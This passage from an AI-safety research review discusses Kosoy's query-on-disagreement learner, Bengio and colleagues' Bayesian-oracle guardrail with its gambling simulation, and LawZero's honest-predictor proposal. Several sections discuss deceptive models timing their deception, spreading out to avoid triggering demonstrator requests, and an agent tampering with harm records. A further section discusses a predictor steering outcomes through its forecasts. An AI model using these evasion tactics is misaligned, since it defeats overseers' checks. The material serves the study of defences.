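Kosoy sketched an algorithm that makes this more precise for a deterministic demonstrator choosing between two actions. Suppose the true model has a prior weight of at least δ, and all harmful models together have at most ε. The learner discards models with a weight below δ. It then acts without asking if all remaining models predict the same action, or if the models predicting one action outweigh the others by more than ε. In the second case, removing the harmful models would not change the action. While much more than ε of the weight remains, the learner asks only when the models are split nearly evenly by weight, so each answer eliminates about half the weight. After that, at most about ε/δ models are left, and each answer eliminates at least one. The total number of requests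 is roughly log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ.

Suppose at most 15 of the 1,024 switching rules are harmful, though nobody knows which. For the first 504 steps, the learner prints 1 without asking. At step 505, the learner finds that 505 rules predict 0 and 519 predict 1. The margin is now 14, so the learner asks, and the answer eliminates 505 rules. It needs 24 requests in total, compared with 1,023 when every rule has a veto.

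The saving disappears when ε/δ is large. The commenter who had raised the hard case thought the ratio could well be 2^100 or more. At that ratio, a demonstrator answering a billion requests a second would need about 40 trillion years. If the demonstrator's choices are partly random, harmful models can shift probabilities by small amounts, and the commenter expected the number of requests to grow with the square of the ratio.

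A ratio of 2^100 requires a difference in length of only 100 bits, which is one part in ten billion if the models are a trillion bits long. Cohen's best guess was that a deceptive model is longer than the true one, because it has to work out the truth and also decide when to deceive. The part that works out the truth should be shorter by itself. The commenter answered that a part can be longer than the whole when a short program generates a long one and then runs it. A deceptive planner might find a compact way to reconstruct the demonstrator that no equally short honest model uses. The commenter added that if Cohen were right, developers could use the shortest model that fits and would not need a consensus.

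In *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, Demski also doubts that length can separate the two kinds of model. A short piece of added code might turn any harmless hypothesis into a deceptive one. When the data describe people with goals, an accurate hypothesis already has to represent goals and planning, so a deceptive one may need few extra bits for them. This makes it hard to prove that harmful models are always longer by a useful amount, but it doesn't show that they outweigh the true one.

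Weight alone also doesn't determine the number of requests. Cohen pointed out that one harmful model with a billion times the true model's weight takes only one request to expose. The commenter replied that adding bits to a deceptive model 100 bits shorter than the true one gives about 2^100 variants, none longer than the true model. If the added bits do nothing, all the variants fail together and one answer eliminates them. The variants are a problem if the added bits change when each one deceives.

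Cohen expected many deceptive models to choose the same moments to act, because they would have much more to gain at some moments than at others. The commenter thought that a capable model would avoid a moment many others had chosen, since the disagreement would trigger a request to the demonstrator. Cohen answered that spreading out helps the other deceptive models by using up the demonstrator's time, but doesn't benefit the model that fails first. Neither argument shows how many requests a real learner would need.

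### The cost of running many models

Even if a person could answer all the requests, the computer would have to run every model with enough weight. The same commenter expected efficient algorithms to mostly run one hypothesis. If so, running all these models could multiply the computation needed for each prediction by ε/δ. For a ratio of 1,000, developers would have to run about a thousand large networks instead of one.

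Kosoy replied that an efficient algorithm doesn't need to run every hypothesis and can probably still consider several plausible ones. Her example was a deceptive model, which runs efficiently even though it has to keep track of both its own situation and the world it is trying to deceive. The commenter objected that nobody knows how to write such an algorithm, and that a deceptive model has an easier task because it only needs to consider a short list of hypotheses. Kosoy answered that the learner doesn't have to find every hypothesis either, as long as it finds the true one. She hoped for a principle that whenever a learner finds a hypothesis, it also finds whatever that hypothesis has found, but she had no proof.

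One of her suggestions was that, for each prediction, the learner could train a second network to give the opposite answer and compare how long the two networks take to train or how large their weights are. If the opposite answer is almost as easy to learn, the learner has found a serious rival hypothesis without computing the whole posterior. This needs far fewer networks at a time, but the comparison is only as reliable as the search for the second network. A single network can also represent several sources internally, as the previous section described, but it may not represent the rivals to its own rule.

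The learner also needs a safe way to wait. A demonstrator may be unable to answer before a moving car reaches an obstacle, and many systems might stop at the same time. Kosoy listed the assumption that asking never makes a safe situation unsafe, and said it should be questioned.

Another commenter at first thought the result assumed the problem away by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. The commenter withdrew this objection after others explained that the Bayesian updating represents the training process, which selects among models that may be deceptive. The remaining worry was that most of the danger comes from the ways gradient descent differs from Bayesian updating.

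### Bounding harm with a Bayesian oracle

The theorem that keeps the true model in the set also supports a method for checking another system's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a guardrail that estimates the probability of harm before an agent acts and rejects actions that are too risky. Here the hypotheses are theories about the world, and each gives a probability of harm for every action.

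The guardrail builds the same kind of set and uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory in it. Let δ now be an accepted chance of failure. If α is less than δ·w, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds this estimate at any step or for any action. The theorem assumes realizability and an exact posterior but doesn't require independent data.

The posterior average would not give this guarantee. Suppose a theory with 1 percent of the posterior assigns a 90 percent chance of harm, and all the others assign 0.1 percent. The average is about 1 percent, so a guardrail that rejects risks above 10 percent would allow the action. If the first theory is true, the average understates the risk by a factor of 90. A guardrail that uses the highest estimate would reject the action as long as that theory is in the set.

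For independent and identically distributed data, Bengio and colleagues prove a version that needs only one cautious theory, the one with the largest product of posterior weight and estimated probability of harm. After enough observations, its estimate is always at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem doesn't include a bound on the number of observations needed.

The guardrails were tested on a small simulated gambling task. In each episode, a hidden string of ten binary digits determines the average reward of ten actions, so there are 1,024 theories. A reward above a fixed limit counts as an explosion and ends the episode, which makes the most profitable actions the most dangerous. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. When α was close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values,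 the guardrail performed about as well as one that used the posterior average. With equal prior weights, a 99 percent guarantee requires α below about 0.00001, which is towards the low end of the range, where the guardrail allows very little.

The simulation also showed that a limit on the risk of each action can be misleading. Even a guardrail that used the true theory failed to prevent many explosions when it allowed a risk of 10 percent per action. Taking that risk 25 times gives a 93 percent probability of at least one explosion.

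A small α can also help prevent an agent from tampering with the records of harm. As long as the equipment that records harm works properly, the theories "this causes harm" and "this causes a record of harm" fit the data equally well. If a single theory made all the predictions, it might be the second, and an agent could then satisfy the guardrail by tampering with the records. With both theories in the set, the guardrail can reject the first attempt at tampering, provided tampering counts as harmful under the first theory.

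Bengio and colleagues leave several practical problems open. Developers would have to approximate the posterior and search it for cautious theories while the system runs. They would also have to prevent the agent from finding actions whose risk the trained estimator gets wrong. The simulation avoids the first two problems because a computer can go through all 1,024 theories.

### One predictor trained towards the posterior

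A more recent plan, from the research organization LawZero, replaces the list of theories with one trained network. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes training the network to approximate a Bayesian posterior over statements in ordinary language. The probability it assigns to a statement should match the one that averaging over all the hypotheses would give. A separate guardrail releases or withholds each answer based on the network's estimates of harm.

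The training data separate facts from people's claims. Most text is recorded in a form such as "this author claimed X", and the network must also estimate whether X is true. This should prevent it from simply imitating people, including their goals and deceptions. The paper specifies what converting text into such records must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for doing it.

The training must also be consequence-invariant, meaning that nothing in it rewards a predictor for what happens when people use its predictions. In the paper's example, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and publishing any forecast between 25 and 75 percent for "up" makes that the actual probability. A predictor could steer the number to 10 by forecasting a 75 percent chance of "up" when the number is below 10 and a 25 percent chance when it is above. If the predictor itself were invariant, it would have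 to treat mirror images alike, so its forecast for "up" at −5 would have to equal its forecast for "down" at 5, and it couldn't steer to 10 from both sides. It could still steer to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the training, since a partly trained predictor will make lopsided errors, and they acknowledge that invariance is hard to verify from a system's behaviour.

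The main theorem concerns which predictor training returns. It groups the possible predictors by their training loss and states that, at any point in training,

P(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss, measured under the random distribution that training starts from. C limits the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. This bound follows from the definitions of C and R at each level of loss, and averaging over the levels preserves it. How reassuring the bound is depends on R and C. The paper argues that both are small but does not prove it.

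Training can favour some functions by accident, which weakens the argument that C is small because dangerous predictors earn no reward for their consequences. In the MNIST experiments with partly random labels, training returned one group of functions about 100 times as often as the posterior would have. Those functions weren't dangerous, and the comparison was with a posterior instead of a level of loss, but the result shows that a large C doesn't require a reward for consequences.

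The argument for a small R is that serious harm would require many coordinated false answers about safety, which a random predictor is very unlikely to give. But one hidden goal could make all these answers wrong together, and then R depends on how many settings of the weights contain such a goal. Bengio and colleagues recognize this possibility, but they expect a hidden goal either to appear in the system's explanations or to produce a pattern of errors that remains rare at every level of loss. This is a counting argument about predictors, and it has the same problem as counting arguments about goals, because nobody knows how much of the weight space each kind of computation occupies.

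The paper has no experimental section. Its guarantee also compares the predictor with the posterior rather than the truth, so it doesn't cover dangers that the posterior underestimates. In the example where a minority theory correctly predicted harm, a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would report a risk of about 1 percent. The 2024 guardrail could catch that danger because it evaluated the theories separately, but a network that outputs only their average gives it no separate theories to compare.
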